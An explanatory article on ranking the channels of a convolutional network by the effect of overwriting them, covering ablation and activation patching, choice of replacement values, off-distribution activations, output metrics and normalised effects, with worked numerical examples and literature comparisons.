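# Ranking the channels of a convolutional layer by the effect of intervening on them

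## Channels, interventions and what the ranking claims

A convolutional neural network is an image-recognition program whose behaviour depends on numerical weights. Training sets these weights by repeatedly correcting the network on labelled examples. The network's main building block, the convolutional layer, computes many filtered versions of its input in parallel. Each of these outputs is called a *channel*, and a layer may have dozens or hundreds of them. The channels are not labelled, so finding out which ones the network's answers depend on requires experiments.

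In one such experiment, the experimenter overwrites one channel while the network processes an image, records how the output changes, and averages the change over many images. After repeating this for each channel, the experimenter sorts the channels by the result. A small example comes from Northeastern University's *DS4440 // practical neural networks // fall 2024* (2024), a course that Byron Wallace taught. The question in the course notes for one homework, *Activation Patching*, is which of the 64 channels in the last convolutional layer of a small digit classifier matters most for telling 7s from 1s.

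### From image to logits

A greyscale digit enters the network as a grid of brightness values. A *filter* is a much smaller grid of weights, often three by three. To apply it, the network lays the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each weight by the pixel beneath it, adds up the products and adds a constant, the bias. That gives one number. Sliding the filter across the image gives a whole grid of numbers, the *feature map*. In later layers the input is itself a stack of feature maps, and each filter has one slice of weights for every map in the stack. In symbols, channel $c$ at position $(i,j)$ has the value

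$$z_c(i,j) = \beta_c + \sum_k \sum_{u,v} w_{c,k}(u,v)\, x_k(i+u,\, j+v),$$

where $k$ runs over the input maps and $(u,v)$ over the cells of the filter. Because the same weights apply at every position, a feature map records where in the image a pattern occurs and how strongly. Two settings fix its size: the *padding*, a border of extra pixels around the image, and the *stride*, the number of pixels the filter moves at each step. The programming exercise *Build a CNN* shows both by running one fixed filter over a photograph; a stride of two yields a coarser map.

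Other operations usually come after the filter. *Batch normalisation* subtracts a mean from the channel's values, divides by a standard deviation, and then applies a learned scale and shift. During training, the mean and standard deviation come from the current batch of images. After training, the network uses stored averages, so the operation is a fixed scaling and shift of each channel. *ReLU* replaces every negative value with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. *Pooling* shrinks the map, for example by keeping only the largest number in each two-by-two block. Protopapas, Glickman and Tanner use a four-by-four grid in their lecture slides on convolutional networks, with the rows 2 4 8 3, 9 3 4 2, 5 4 6 3 and 2 3 1 3. Pooling it this way leaves 9 and 8 in the top row and 5 and 6 in the bottom row.

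After the last convolutional layer, a final linear layer computes ten raw scores, called *logits*, one for each digit. Each logit is a weighted sum of the layer's inputs, and the network predicts the digit with the largest one. The comparison between 7 and 1 uses the *logit difference* $y = \ell_7 - \ell_1$, which is positive when 7 has the higher logit. When softmax converts the logits into probabilities, $y$ equals $\log(p_7/p_1)$, so it does not depend on the other eight logits.

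Whether to rank channels, single pixels of a feature map or mixtures of several channels is an open question, and *The Quest for the Right Mediator* (2024) devotes much of its survey to the choice of unit. One argument for single units is that functions such as ReLU act on each unit separately, which distinguishes the units from arbitrary directions in the space of activations (Bereska and Gavves, *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety*, 2024). *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2018) compared removing single channels from two image classifiers with removing randomly rotated directions, each of which mixed many channels. Removing a single channel did more concentrated damage to particular classes.

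### Overwriting one channel

An *intervention* sets part of the network to chosen values during a forward pass (one run from image to logits) and lets the later layers compute from those values. *Causal Abstractions of Neural Networks* (Geiger et al., 2021) defines it on a system of equations, where the chosen variables take the assigned values and every other variable keeps its equation. In the digit classifier, overwriting one channel leaves the weights and the other 63 channels' feature maps unchanged, so only values downstream of the overwritten channel can change.

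An *ablation* replaces a channel's feature map with values that don't depend on the input image, such as zeros or the channel's average over many images. *Patching* replaces it with the same channel's feature map from a second image. The choice of replacement can change the ranking.

Patching takes three runs. Suppose the *base image* is a handwritten 1 and the *source image* is a 7. The first run processes the 7 and stores its feature maps. The second processes the 1 and records the logit difference, say −6. The third processes the 1 again, but replaces channel 12's map with the one stored from the 7 and leaves the other 63 channels unchanged. The logit difference is now −4.5. The *effect* of channel 12 on this pair is the new value minus the old one, +1.5.

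*PatchLens* (2026) explains the technique to non-experts with a language model example. The model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris" and "The Colosseum is in" with "Rome". The experimenter then reruns the Colosseum sentence with a single internal activation copied from the Eiffel Tower run, and checks whether the answer moves towards "Paris".

The names of the runs vary between papers. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) uses pairs of a base input *b* and a source input *s*. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* (2026) uses a clean input, which supplies the activations, and a corrupted input, which receives them. Most confusingly, Cirillo, Amerini and Cavallaro (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks*, use "base run" for the run that supplies the activations, which others call the source.

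Interpreting the effect as causal is better justified here than it would be in medicine. Nobody can observe the same patient both with and without a drug, so a trial has to compare groups. Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, note that neural networks don't have this problem, because an experimenter can run the same input under any intervention. With the weights frozen and no randomness in the forward pass, the intervention is the only possible cause of the +1.5 change.

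### The procedure and its cost

The full procedure for the digit classifier, or for any convolutional network, goes as follows.

1. Train a network from one seed (the number that fixes the random choices of the training run) and freeze its weights.
2. Choose a convolutional layer with $K$ channels, an output $y$ such as the logit difference, and $N$ pairs of base and source images.
3. Run every source image and store the layer's feature maps. Run every base image and record $y$.
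4. For each pair and each channel, run the base image again with that one channel overwritten, and subtract the recorded $y$ from the new one.
5. Average the $N$ differences for each channel. The average is the channel's *effect score*.
6. Sort the channels by effect score.
7. Repeat with networks trained from other seeds and compare the rankings, after working out which channel in one network corresponds to which in another, since the numbering does not carry over.

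Steps 3 to 5 fit in one line. Write $h_c(s_n)$ for the feature map of channel $c$ on the $n$-th source image, and $y(b_n;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(s_n))$ for the output on the $n$-th base image after the overwrite. Then

$$E_c = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\Big[\,y\big(b_n;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(s_n)\big) - y(b_n)\Big].$$

For an ablation, the source images drop out and a fixed value takes the place of $h_c(s_n)$.

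Step 4 needs one forward pass per channel for each image pair, so 64 channels and 500 pairs require 32,000 passes. Step 3 adds 1,000, and five seeds bring the total to 165,000. This takes little compute for a small digit classifier. It takes even less if the program stores the activations of the overwritten layer and recomputes only the later part of the network, since nothing before that layer changes. In the last convolutional layer, very little remains to recompute. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Understand Instructions?* counts a full extra forward pass for every layer and position tested, so a fine-grained search of a large model takes a lot of compute.

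### What a high rank means

A high rank means only that overwriting the channel with the chosen values changes the measured output on the tested inputs. People readily interpret it more broadly.

Whether a channel looks important can depend entirely on which output is measured. Zhou and colleagues trained AlexNet, an early convolutional classifier, to sort photographs into 365 kinds of place. One channel in its last convolutional layer was most active on beds. Removing it lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and by 15 on bedrooms. The channel would therefore rank low if channels were scored by overall accuracy, but near the top if they were scored by accuracy on bedrooms. Similarly, in the digit classifier, a channel's high rank for 7 against 1 is no evidence that it matters for 3 against 8.

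Nor does the rank measure how active a channel is. The arithmetic is easiest to see in a network where only an average over positions and a linear layer come after the last convolutional layer. There the effect of patching channel $c$ is exactly

$$(w_{7,c} - w_{1,c})\,\big(m_c(s) - m_c(b)\big),$$

the gap between the channel's weights for the two classes times the gap between its average activations $m_c$ on the two images. Take some invented numbers. A very active channel averages 5.0 on the 1 and 5.1 on the 7, with a weight gap of 0.4, so its effect is 0.04. A quieter one goes from 0.2 to 1.0 with a weight gap of 1.5, and its effect is 1.2, thirty times as large. (Had one set each channel to zero instead, the first would have come out ahead.)

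The effect of intervening on a channel is also distinct from what the channel responds to, and the evidence on how the two are related has been disputed. In *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018) computed a *selectivity index* for each channel. They took the difference between its mean activity on the class that activates it most and its mean activity on all other classes, and divided it by the sum of the two. The index is 0 for a channel equally active on every class and 1 for a channel active on only one. They also set each feature map to zero and measured how much the network's overall loss increased. In networks trained on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, zeroing more selective channels tended to increase the loss *less* (a rank correlation of −0.428). Most of this correlation came from early layers, and later layers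 showed no relationship. Morcos and colleagues concluded that studying highly selective units may be misleading.

Zhou and colleagues reproduced the weak link between a channel's selectivity and the effect of its removal on overall accuracy. They also scored each channel by the drop in accuracy for the class that its removal hurt most, and on that measure removing selective channels did more damage. The two results are compatible because overall accuracy can hold up while accuracy on one class falls. Even so, selectivity is a poor substitute for removing the channel and measuring the effect. When Zhou and colleagues trained a simple classifier to predict, from a channel's selectivity for each class, which class would suffer most, it was right only 38 per cent of the time, though that is far better than chance with 365 classes. A channel may also respond to several unrelated things, such as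 the unit active on both cats and cars that Bereska and Gavves give as an example. A high effect score for such a unit would not show which of the two mattered.

The last possible confusion is between intervening on a channel and retraining the network without it. *Explaining Deep Learning Models using Causal Inference* (Narendra, Sankaran and colleagues, 2018) describes as standard practice a test in which one removes a component, retrains the network, and compares performance. The paper objects that this takes a lot of computation. The test also measures something different from the effect score, which describes one finished set of weights. Retraining lets the other channels take over the missing one's function, so a digit classifier trained with 63 channels might separate 7s from 1s as well as before, even if overwriting the top-ranked channel in the original network had ruined its answers.

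### Where the method came from

Neuroscientists have long inferred what a brain region does from what an animal or patient can no longer do when that region is damaged. Ablation applies the same reasoning to neural networks, and it had an early practical use in vision. Morcos and colleagues cite pruning work from 2015 and 2017 that removed units to shrink models while keeping their performance. Their own paper used the same operation to explain networks, as did the reply by Zhou and colleagues a few months later. *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks* (2019) applied single-unit ablation to 20 networks, removing each of the 20 units in the first hidden layer in turn and comparing the losses class by class.

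Patching was developed mainly on language models. Vig and colleagues wanted to find which parts of GPT-2, a text-predicting network, carry gender stereotypes. After "The nurse said that", the model made "he" about 0.14 times as likely as "she". Replacing "nurse" with "man" raised the ratio to about 13. They then ran the "nurse" sentence with a single neuron set to its value from the "man" sentence and measured how much the ratio changed. They averaged this effect over 2,873 sentences. This is nearly the procedure above, with sentences in place of images and neurons in place of channels. Changing a tiny fraction of the neurons, mostly in the first layers, was enough to match the effect of changing all of them at once.

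Geiger and colleagues used the same swap for a different purpose. They called it an *interchange intervention* and used it to test whether a network's internal variables behave like those of a simpler causal model written by a person. Meng and colleagues introduced a variant called *causal tracing* in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). As *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) describes it, the method runs the prompt normally, runs it again with noise added to the words that name the subject, then repeats the noisy run with one internal state restored from the normal run. The states that did most to restore the correct answer were in the middle layers, at the last word of the subject. When Meng and colleagues rewrote stored facts, the edits also worked best there, which gives the tracing some independent support.

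Since then, researchers have applied the technique to images again, though often in transformers, which process an image as a sequence of patches, and at a coarser scale than single channels. *Inference Dynamics* (2026) describes growing use of internal interventions in vision models. In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025), the network counts objects, and the measure is the logit difference between "two" and "one". Patching in the activation for an extra object changed the answer from one to two, but only in early layers. Cirillo and colleagues found something similar in a vision transformer that classifies sounds from pictures of their frequencies. Inserting activations from a vacuum-cleaner recording into any of the first three blocks during a run on rain changed the answer to vacuum cleaner. The effects used to rank channels may therefore depend a good deal on the layer chosen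 in step 2.

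## What to put in the channel's place

The values used to overwrite a channel determine what the ranking measures. Some replacements show how much the network uses the channel to tell two classes apart. Others mostly show how much later layers depend on the channel's usual level, or how strongly an unfamiliar value disrupts them.

### The possible replacements

*Zero ablation* replaces the whole feature map with zeros. It needs no second image, and it measures the effect of removing everything the channel supplied, including any part that is the same on every image. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, object that zero has no special meaning for an activation. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) gives the extreme example of an attention head (one of several parallel components in each transformer layer) that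 adds 100 to its output on every input. Zeroing this head could ruin the model's answers even though the head carries no information about the input. The objection is weaker for a convolutional channel after ReLU, because zero is that channel's ordinary output wherever its pattern is absent.

*Mean ablation* replaces the channel's values with their average over a dataset. It keeps the constant part and removes the variation from image to image, so the effect measures how much the network uses that variation. The average can be one number for the whole map or a separate one for each position.

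*Noise* is usually added to the channel's value instead of replacing it, so Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, class it as a partial ablation. They reserve the term *total ablation* for a replacement that is independent of the input image. Adding noise shows how sensitive the output is to disturbance in that channel, and the result depends on the amount of noise. Morcos and colleagues scaled the noise to each unit's own variance. Heimersheim and Nanda report that, with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a language model can still recover the correct answer.

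*Patching* detects only what differs between the source image and the base image. Heimersheim and Nanda illustrate this with the prompt "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" locates components that deal with the landmark, while patching from an Italian version of the Colosseum prompt locates components that deal with the language. Likewise, if every source image is a 7 in thick pen and every base image is a 1 in thin pen, channels that respond to stroke thickness may rank high. Drawing the source image at random from the dataset gives *resample ablation*, which is a total ablation because the source has no connection to the base image.

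The last candidate is the constant that does the least damage to the network's output, which Li and Janson call *optimal ablation*.

### Four channels and several rankings

A small example shows how far the rankings can diverge. In a network where, as before, only an average over positions and a linear layer follow the convolutional layer, the logit difference is $y = k + \sum_c u_c z_c$. Here $z_c$ is channel $c$'s average activation, $u_c$ is the difference between its weights for 7 and 1, and $k$ is a constant. Replacing $z_c$ with $a$ changes $y$ by $u_c(a - z_c)$. In patching, $a$ is the channel's average activation on the source image.

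The table gives invented values for four channels, with the effect of three interventions.

| Channel | $u_c$ | Mean $z_c$ on 7s | Mean $z_c$ on 1s | Patching 7s into 1s | Zeroing on 7s | Two-class mean on 7s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 4 | −5 | −2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 3 | −2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | +2 | −1 |
| 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | −6 | 0 |

Patching ranks the channels in the order 1, 3, 2, 4, from largest effect to smallest. Zeroing moves channel 4 from last to first, followed by channel 1, with channels 2 and 3 tied.

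Both results are correct. Channel 4 has the same average on 7s and 1s, so it doesn't help tell them apart, and swapping its values between the two digits changes nothing. The network still depends on it, because the constant $k$ offsets the 6 points that channel 4 adds on both digits. If $k$ is −7.5, the average logit difference is 3.5 on 7s and −3.5 on 1s, and the classifier works. Zeroing the channel on an average 7 lowers the logit difference from 3.5 to −2.5, so the network classifies it as a 1.

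Mean ablation ranks the channels here in the same order as patching, provided that the mean covers equal numbers of 7s and 1s. The four means are then 1.5, 1.5, 1.5 and 2. Each is halfway between the two class averages, so replacing a 7's value with the mean changes it half as much as replacing it with a 1's value would. The effects are therefore half the size, and they have the opposite sign because the intervention now starts from a 7.

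A mean over all ten digits can break this agreement. If channel 4 averages 0.5 on each of the other eight digits, its ten-digit mean is 0.8, and ablating to that mean on 7s has an effect of $3 \times (0.8 - 2) = -3.6$, which is larger in size than any effect in the table's last column. Noise gives another order. In this linear network, noise with an average of zero has an average effect of zero, so an experimenter would have to rank channels by the spread of the effects. With equal noise in every channel, the spread is proportional to the size of $u_c$, and channel 4 comes first again.

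Real networks show the same kind of disagreement, though the measurements come from language models. Li and Janson scored the attention heads and feed-forward blocks of GPT-2 small on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", where the right continuation is "John". As a reference, they used a ranking from patching in which the source sentence has the same structure but different names. The rank correlation with this reference was 0.590 for zeroing, 0.825 for the mean and 0.907 for the optimal constant. Zhang and Nanda (2024), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, also found that different corruption methods can lead to quite different conclusions about which components matter.

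### States that the later layers never meet

In the four-channel example, an unusual combination of activations affects only the sum it enters, but in a deeper network it can switch on units that normal images never activate. The measured effect then partly reflects computation the network does not perform in ordinary use.

Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that swapping single values between examples tends to create such combinations. For example, suppose the joint values of two channels, over all images of a class, fill a disc of radius $r$. One image lies at $(r, 0)$ from the centre and another at $(0, r)$. Combining the first channel's value from the first image with the second channel's value from the second image gives $(r, r)$, which is outside the disc, at distance $r\sqrt{2}$ from the centre.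 Swaps are certain to stay inside the region only if it is a box with sides parallel to the axes, which would require each channel's range to be independent of the others.

Grant and colleagues also built a tiny network to show how this can mislead. One of its ReLU units computes $\max(0,\, h_1 + h_2 - h_3 - h_4)$. The four natural inputs are $(1,0,1,0)$ and $(0,1,1,0)$ for class A, and $(0,0,1,0)$ and $(0,0,1,1)$ for class B. The unit outputs zero on all of them. When they added the average difference between the classes to a class B input, the network changed its classification to A, but only because this unit became active.

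In the same network, setting the value $h_3$ to 0 on the first class A input also turns the unit on and raises the network's score for A from 0.25 to 1.25. A ranking by zero ablation would count this as evidence that $h_3$ matters for A, even though $h_3$ is 1 on every natural input and so carries no information about the class. Mean ablation would leave the network unchanged, since the mean of $h_3$ is 1.

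Rejecting every intervention that creates an unnatural state would be too strict. Li and Janson point out that the other neurons in a layer usually determine a neuron's value almost exactly, so nearly any change to one neuron creates a combination of values that the network has not produced before. Much of this is harmless. If the next layer's weights cancel the unusual part, it doesn't affect the output.

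Separating the harmless cases from the harmful ones is difficult. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models, each inactive on all the test prompts but able to activate during an intervention. They then tested whether the distance of the new activations from normal ones identified the interventions that succeeded only through a planted pathway. On a task about gendered pronouns, the distance to the nearest normal activation did worse than chance in every model, because the misleading interventions tended to produce activations closer to normal than the others did. A better test restricts later units to the range they cover in ordinary runs and measures how much of the effect disappears. This test worked when individual units left their normal range, but was unreliable when only their combination was abnormal.

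How often this happens without planted pathways is less clear. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 per cent of successful interventions depended on units outside their normal range. In the larger Qwen2.5-7B, the share was about 30 per cent on one grammar task, but only for an intervention optimised by a search that avoided the directions known to matter. Overwriting a channel with a recorded feature map involves no such search, which is some reason to expect less trouble. These figures can't be used to infer the rate in convolutional networks, but the same range test would be easy to run there.

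### The constant that minimises loss

Li and Janson start by asking how well the model could have done without the component. They distinguish two ways a replacement does damage. *Deletion* removes information that the component carried about the input. *Spoofing* inserts misleading information, which may make the network treat the input as a different one or put later layers in an incoherent state. A measure of importance should capture deletion, and any spoofing inflates the measure.

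Their remedy is to choose the replacement by optimisation. For channel $c$, the constant is

$$a_c^* = \arg\min_a\; \mathbb{E}_x\, L\big(M(x;\, h_c \leftarrow a),\; M(x)\big),$$

where $M(x)$ is the network's normal output on image $x$, $M(x;\, h_c \leftarrow a)$ is its output after the overwrite, and $L$ measures the discrepancy between them. The average discrepancy that remains at $a_c^*$ is the channel's importance. There is no formula for the constant in general, so Li and Janson start from the mean and improve it by gradient descent, the same method that trains networks.

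No total ablation can do less damage than replacing the channel with the best constant. A random replacement that is independent of the image amounts to a mixture of constants, so its expected loss is the average of their losses, which can't be lower than the loss of the best one. In the four-channel example with squared error as $L$, the best constant is the mean of $z_c$, and the remaining loss is $u_c^2$ times the variance of $z_c$. The best constant can differ from the mean when non-linear layers follow.

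For the median component in GPT-2 small, the loss from the optimal constant was 11.1 per cent of the loss from zeroing, 33.0 per cent of the loss from the mean and 17.7 per cent of the loss from resampling. If one accepts Li and Janson's definition of importance, most of the loss from zeroing came from spoofing.

That definition is open to dispute. Li and Janson acknowledge that there may be no canonical definition of importance, and that the optimised constant may activate mechanisms the network did not previously use for the task. A constant that minimises loss doesn't necessarily put the network in a natural state. The score is also unsigned, so it does not show whether a channel favours 7 or 1. For a convolutional channel, one must also decide whether to optimise a single constant for all positions or a separate one for each. Separate constants give the optimiser far more room to compensate.

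### Zero against the mean in image classifiers

In convolutional networks trained on CIFAR-10, Morcos and colleagues replaced more and more feature maps with either zeros or their means, which they computed separately at each position. Accuracy fell significantly faster with the means. One would expect the opposite, because among constants the mean has the smallest average squared distance from the channel's actual values, and it leaves the average input to the next layer unchanged. Morcos and colleagues used zeros for the rest of their experiments and noted that studies of pruning generally did the same.

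One possible explanation is that many channels are zero on most images. Suppose a channel is 0 on 90 of 100 images and 10 on the other 10. Its mean is 1, a value it never takes. Zeroing the channel changes it on only 10 images, while replacing it with its mean changes it on all 100. The effect of one channel is slight, but when hundreds of channels are set to their means, the next layer receives a weak signal for every pattern at once. *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024) tests the most frequent value as a replacement, which would be zero for this channel. A second possible explanation is that averaging position by position produces a blurred map, unlike the sharp maps of individual images. Morcos and colleagues tested neither explanation.

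Another candidate is *dropout*, a training method that sets randomly chosen units to zero. Li and Janson argue that a network trained this way learns to treat zero as a sign that a unit carries no information. They add that dropout tends to spread the same computation over many units, which makes any single one look less important. But dropout probably doesn't explain the CIFAR-10 result, since the dropout experiments that Morcos and colleagues describe used fully connected networks on digits.

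Amjad, Liu and Geiger (2018), in *Understanding Individual Neuron Importance Using Information Theory*, could not reproduce the advantage of zero in general. They worked with fully connected networks and averaged over 35 or 50 random initialisations for each setting. In ReLU networks trained with dropout on digits or clothing images, zero was the gentler choice, with large differences in the second hidden layer. Without dropout, but with a penalty on large weights, the mean was sometimes gentler. The outcome also depended on the activation function and on the order in which they removed the neurons. They observe that ablating a neuron to a constant is equivalent to deleting it and adjusting the biases of the next layer. The whole dispute is therefore about which bias suits the damaged network. (For a convolutional channel with one constant everywhere, the equivalence holds except near the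 border, where the filter also covers padding.)

The evidence from language models is mixed as well. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) found zeroing so damaging that the reduced model had to keep more components to perform well. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026) found that zero, mean and resampled values gave results within seven points of each other when the experiment replaced only the components needed for a prediction. When it kept those and replaced everything else, 33 per cent of predictions survived with zeros, 5 per cent with means and 3 per cent with resampled values. This fits the result of Morcos and colleagues in that they too replaced many units at once. Their comparison therefore gives little evidence of how channels would rank when replaced one at a time with zeros or means, which is the case that matters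 here.

### Before or after normalisation and ReLU

A channel passes through several operations between its filter and the next layer, and an experimenter can overwrite it at any point. With ablation, the point matters. Suppose that someone removes a channel by setting its filter's weights and bias to zero. The raw value $r$ is then 0 at every position, but batch normalisation comes next and turns it into

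$$\gamma\,\frac{0 - \mu}{\sigma} + \delta,$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the stored mean and standard deviation, and $\gamma$ and $\delta$ are the learned scale and shift. With $\mu = -2$, $\sigma = 1$, $\gamma = 1$ and $\delta = 0.5$, the result is 2.5, which ReLU leaves unchanged. The supposedly absent channel now outputs 2.5 everywhere on every image. Setting only $\gamma$ to zero doesn't solve this, because the constant $\delta$ remains. Li and Janson note that some pruning methods rely on exactly that constant. To get a true zero, one can overwrite the feature map after ReLU. Morcos and colleagues likewise altered activations and left the weights alone.

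The result of mean ablation also depends on whether the mean is taken before or after ReLU. If a channel's values before ReLU are −3, −3, −3 and 5, their mean is −1, which ReLU turns into 0. After ReLU the values are 0, 0, 0 and 5, with a mean of 1.25. Two programs that both replace the channel with its mean can therefore insert different values.

Patching a whole map avoids these discrepancies. ReLU, pooling and normalisation with stored averages all treat each channel separately, so copying the map before them gives the same result as copying it after. This fails if the network is in training mode, because the effect then depends on the other images in the batch.

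Changing the weights that lead *out* of a channel also avoids the problem with normalisation. Ahmad, Bereux and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Analysis for Robust Interpretability of Neural Networks*, multiplied these weights by a factor between 0 and 1, where 0 removes the channel's influence. Across 1,000 runs with factors up to about 0.5, between 98 and 100 per cent of the important nodes appeared in every run. This suggests that the results depend little on the factor, but it doesn't show that they would hold for a different replacement. In the four-channel network, a factor $f$ produces an effect of $-(1-f)\,u_c z_c$, so every factor below 1 ranks the channels in the same order as zeroing.

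### Residual blocks and mixed channels

Many image classifiers contain *residual blocks*, which compute a correction and add it to their input. Suppose channel 12 enters a block with the value 3 and the block's correction is −1, so the output is 2. Zeroing the correction before the addition raises the output by 1, to 3. Zeroing the channel after the addition lowers it by 2, to 0. The first intervention removes only this block's contribution, while the second also removes the contributions of all earlier blocks.

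Channel numbers inside a residual block may not match those at its output. Some blocks end with a convolution that mixes the internal channels, so internal channel 12 feeds many output channels. Zeroing output channel 12 then removes a mixture of internal channels rather than internal channel 12.

Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found this mistake in an existing program for transformers. In GPT-2, each layer joins the outputs of its 12 attention heads and multiplies them by a matrix that mixes them. The program zeroed a slice *after* this multiplication, but removing a single head requires zeroing its slice *before* it. Huang scored all 144 heads both ways on a task of repeating a sequence of words. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.057 and shared none of their top five heads. Sampling noise is an unlikely explanation, since the correct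 ranking barely changed on a second set of examples. In a smaller model, DistilGPT2, the correlation was 0.001.

Both versions look like "zero head $h$" in the code, and both produce a plausible ranking. Huang's safeguard is a set of automatic tests that also apply directly to convolutional networks. The tests check that the intervention zeroes the requested values, that it leaves neighbouring values unchanged, and that removing it restores the original output.

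### Whole maps, single positions and objects that move

Patching a whole feature map also copies its spatial layout from the source image. The layout has no effect if the network only averages the map over positions afterwards. If another convolution follows, however, its filters combine all channels at the same location. When the source digit is in the upper left and the base digit is in the lower right, the patched channel indicates a stroke where the other 63 channels indicate blank paper. That combination may never have occurred in training, in which case the measured effect reflects the mismatch as well as the digit.

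Overwriting a single position gives more detail but depends even more on alignment. Suppose a two-by-two map has an 8 in the top left for the source, an 8 in the bottom right for the base, and zeros elsewhere. With averaging and a weight gap of 1, patching the whole map has no effect, but patching only the top left cell has an effect of +2 and patching only the bottom right cell has an effect of −2. These single-cell effects come from where the objects are and don't show which class the channel favours.

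Researchers who work with text can avoid much of this problem by using sentence pairs that match word for word except at a few positions, and Li and Janson note that this form of patching relies heavily on such matches. Pairs of centred handwritten digits come fairly close to matching in this way, but pairs of dog photographs usually do not. Experimenters can restrict the experiment to pairs in which the objects overlap, or they can keep the base image's map and scale it to have the source map's average. Scaling changes the channel's strength without moving its pattern, but it is impossible when the base map is zero everywhere.

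## From output changes to one score per channel

Overwriting a channel changes all ten logits, by different amounts on different images. To rank the channels, an experimenter has to reduce these changes to one number per channel. That means choosing a measure of the output, deciding whether to rescale it, and averaging over a set of images. Each choice can change the ranking, and the limited number of images adds sampling error.

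### Logit difference, probability, loss and accuracy

Suppose a network starts with a different logit difference $y$ between 7 and 1 on each of three images of a 7, and removing a channel lowers each difference by 2. If the other eight digits have negligible probability, the probability of 7 is $p = 1/(1+e^{-y})$. The *loss*, which training is meant to reduce, is usually the cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for an image of a 7.

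| Logit difference | Change in the probability of 7 | Change in loss | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 to 4 | −1.6 points | +0.016 | stays right |
| 1 to −1 | −46.2 points | +1.00 | turns wrong |
| −4 to −6 | −1.6 points | +1.98 | stays wrong |

The channel contributes the same amount on all three images, but its effect on probability is thirty times larger on the doubtful image than on the other two. Heimersheim and Nanda note the same effect in language models, where adding 2 to a logit can raise the probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting value. They prefer the logit difference because the contributions of a transformer's components to the logits are mostly additive. The contributions of convolutional channels are exactly additive when the channels reach the logits only through averaging and a linear layer.

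Loss barely changes on an image that the network classifies correctly with confidence, but on one that it confidently gets wrong, loss changes almost as much as the logit difference. The average change in loss therefore mostly reflects the images that the network gets wrong or only narrowly right. This makes it useful for studying what keeps the error rate down, which is how Morcos and colleagues used it.

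Accuracy changes only when an image's classification switches between right and wrong. Suppose that five images of a 7 have logit differences of 0.5, 3, 4, 5 and 6. Removing channel A lowers all of them by 2, and removing channel B lowers all of them by 0.6. Each removal causes only the first image to be misclassified, so each lowers accuracy by 20 points. Removing channel C lowers the first image's logit difference by 0.4 and the other four by 2. This doesn't change accuracy, although C's average effect of −1.68 is nearly three times B's. Also, with 500 images, accuracy can change only in steps of 0.2 points, which is likely to leave many of the 64 channels tied.

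Probability can also hide negative effects when the model already gives the class a probability near zero on the base image. Zhang and Nanda patched attention heads in GPT-2 small on sentences where the model has to choose between two names. Earlier work had found two heads that make the correct name less likely. In the base run, the correct name had an average probability of 0.03, so a patch could lower it by at most 0.03 on average. Their threshold for detecting a harmful head, two standard deviations below the mean effect, was −0.027. One of the two heads scored −0.022 and was missed, but it was detected when they used the logit difference instead. When they used unrelated names in the base sentence, the probability of the correct name fell to 0.0005 and neither head was detected. In the digit classifier, if an image of a 1 has a logit difference of −6, the probability of 7 is about 0.0025,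 so patching a channel can lower it by only about that much, however strongly the patch counts against 7.

*CausAdv* (Debbi, 2024) ranks the filters of a network's last convolutional layer by how much the predicted class's probability drops without each one. It scores them on a single image per class, the one with the highest confidence, where probability is least sensitive to changes in the logits. For example, reducing a logit difference from 10 to 8 lowers the probability by 0.03 percentage points. This doesn't change the order of the filters on one image, because probability always rises and falls with the log-odds of the class. Averaging the drops over several images or comparing them between classes would introduce distortion.

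The logit difference can also give false positives. On a 1 with a logit difference of −6, any damage that pushes the logits closer together raises the difference, whether or not the channel carries information about 7s. Heimersheim and Nanda warn of this and advise checking the individual logits. Another possible check is to patch from a second 1 instead of a 7. If this raises the logit difference about as much, the original effect probably came from damage rather than evidence for a 7.

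A logit difference also covers only two classes. For questions with four possible answers, *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025) measures the change in the correct answer's logit relative to the change in the mean logit of all four. A similar measure for digits would be the logit of 7 minus the mean logit of all ten. *KL divergence* compares all the probabilities before and after the intervention, but it is never negative, so it doesn't show whether a channel helps or hurts. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest computing several measures, since each takes little computation after the forward pass, and trusting the logit difference most where they disagree.

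### Dividing by the gap between the two images

An effect of +1.5 is large if the 7 and the 1 differ by 2 in logit difference, and small if they differ by 12. The *normalised effect* takes this gap into account:

$$R_c = \frac{y\big(b;\, h_c \leftarrow h_c(s)\big) - y(b)}{y(s) - y(b)}.$$

If $y$ is −6 on the 1, −4.5 after the patch and +6 on the 7, then $R_c$ is 1.5/12, or 0.125. A value of 0 means the patch left $y$ unchanged, and 1 means patching that one channel moved $y$ to its value on the source image. Most values lie between 0 and 1, but $R_c$ is negative when the patch moves $y$ away from its value on the source image.

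Some software uses a different denominator. *reward-lens* (2026), a library for studying networks that score language models' answers, divides by the original difference alone, so 1 means the patch has removed the preference entirely. In the digit example, this gives 1.5/6 = 0.25, twice the value above.

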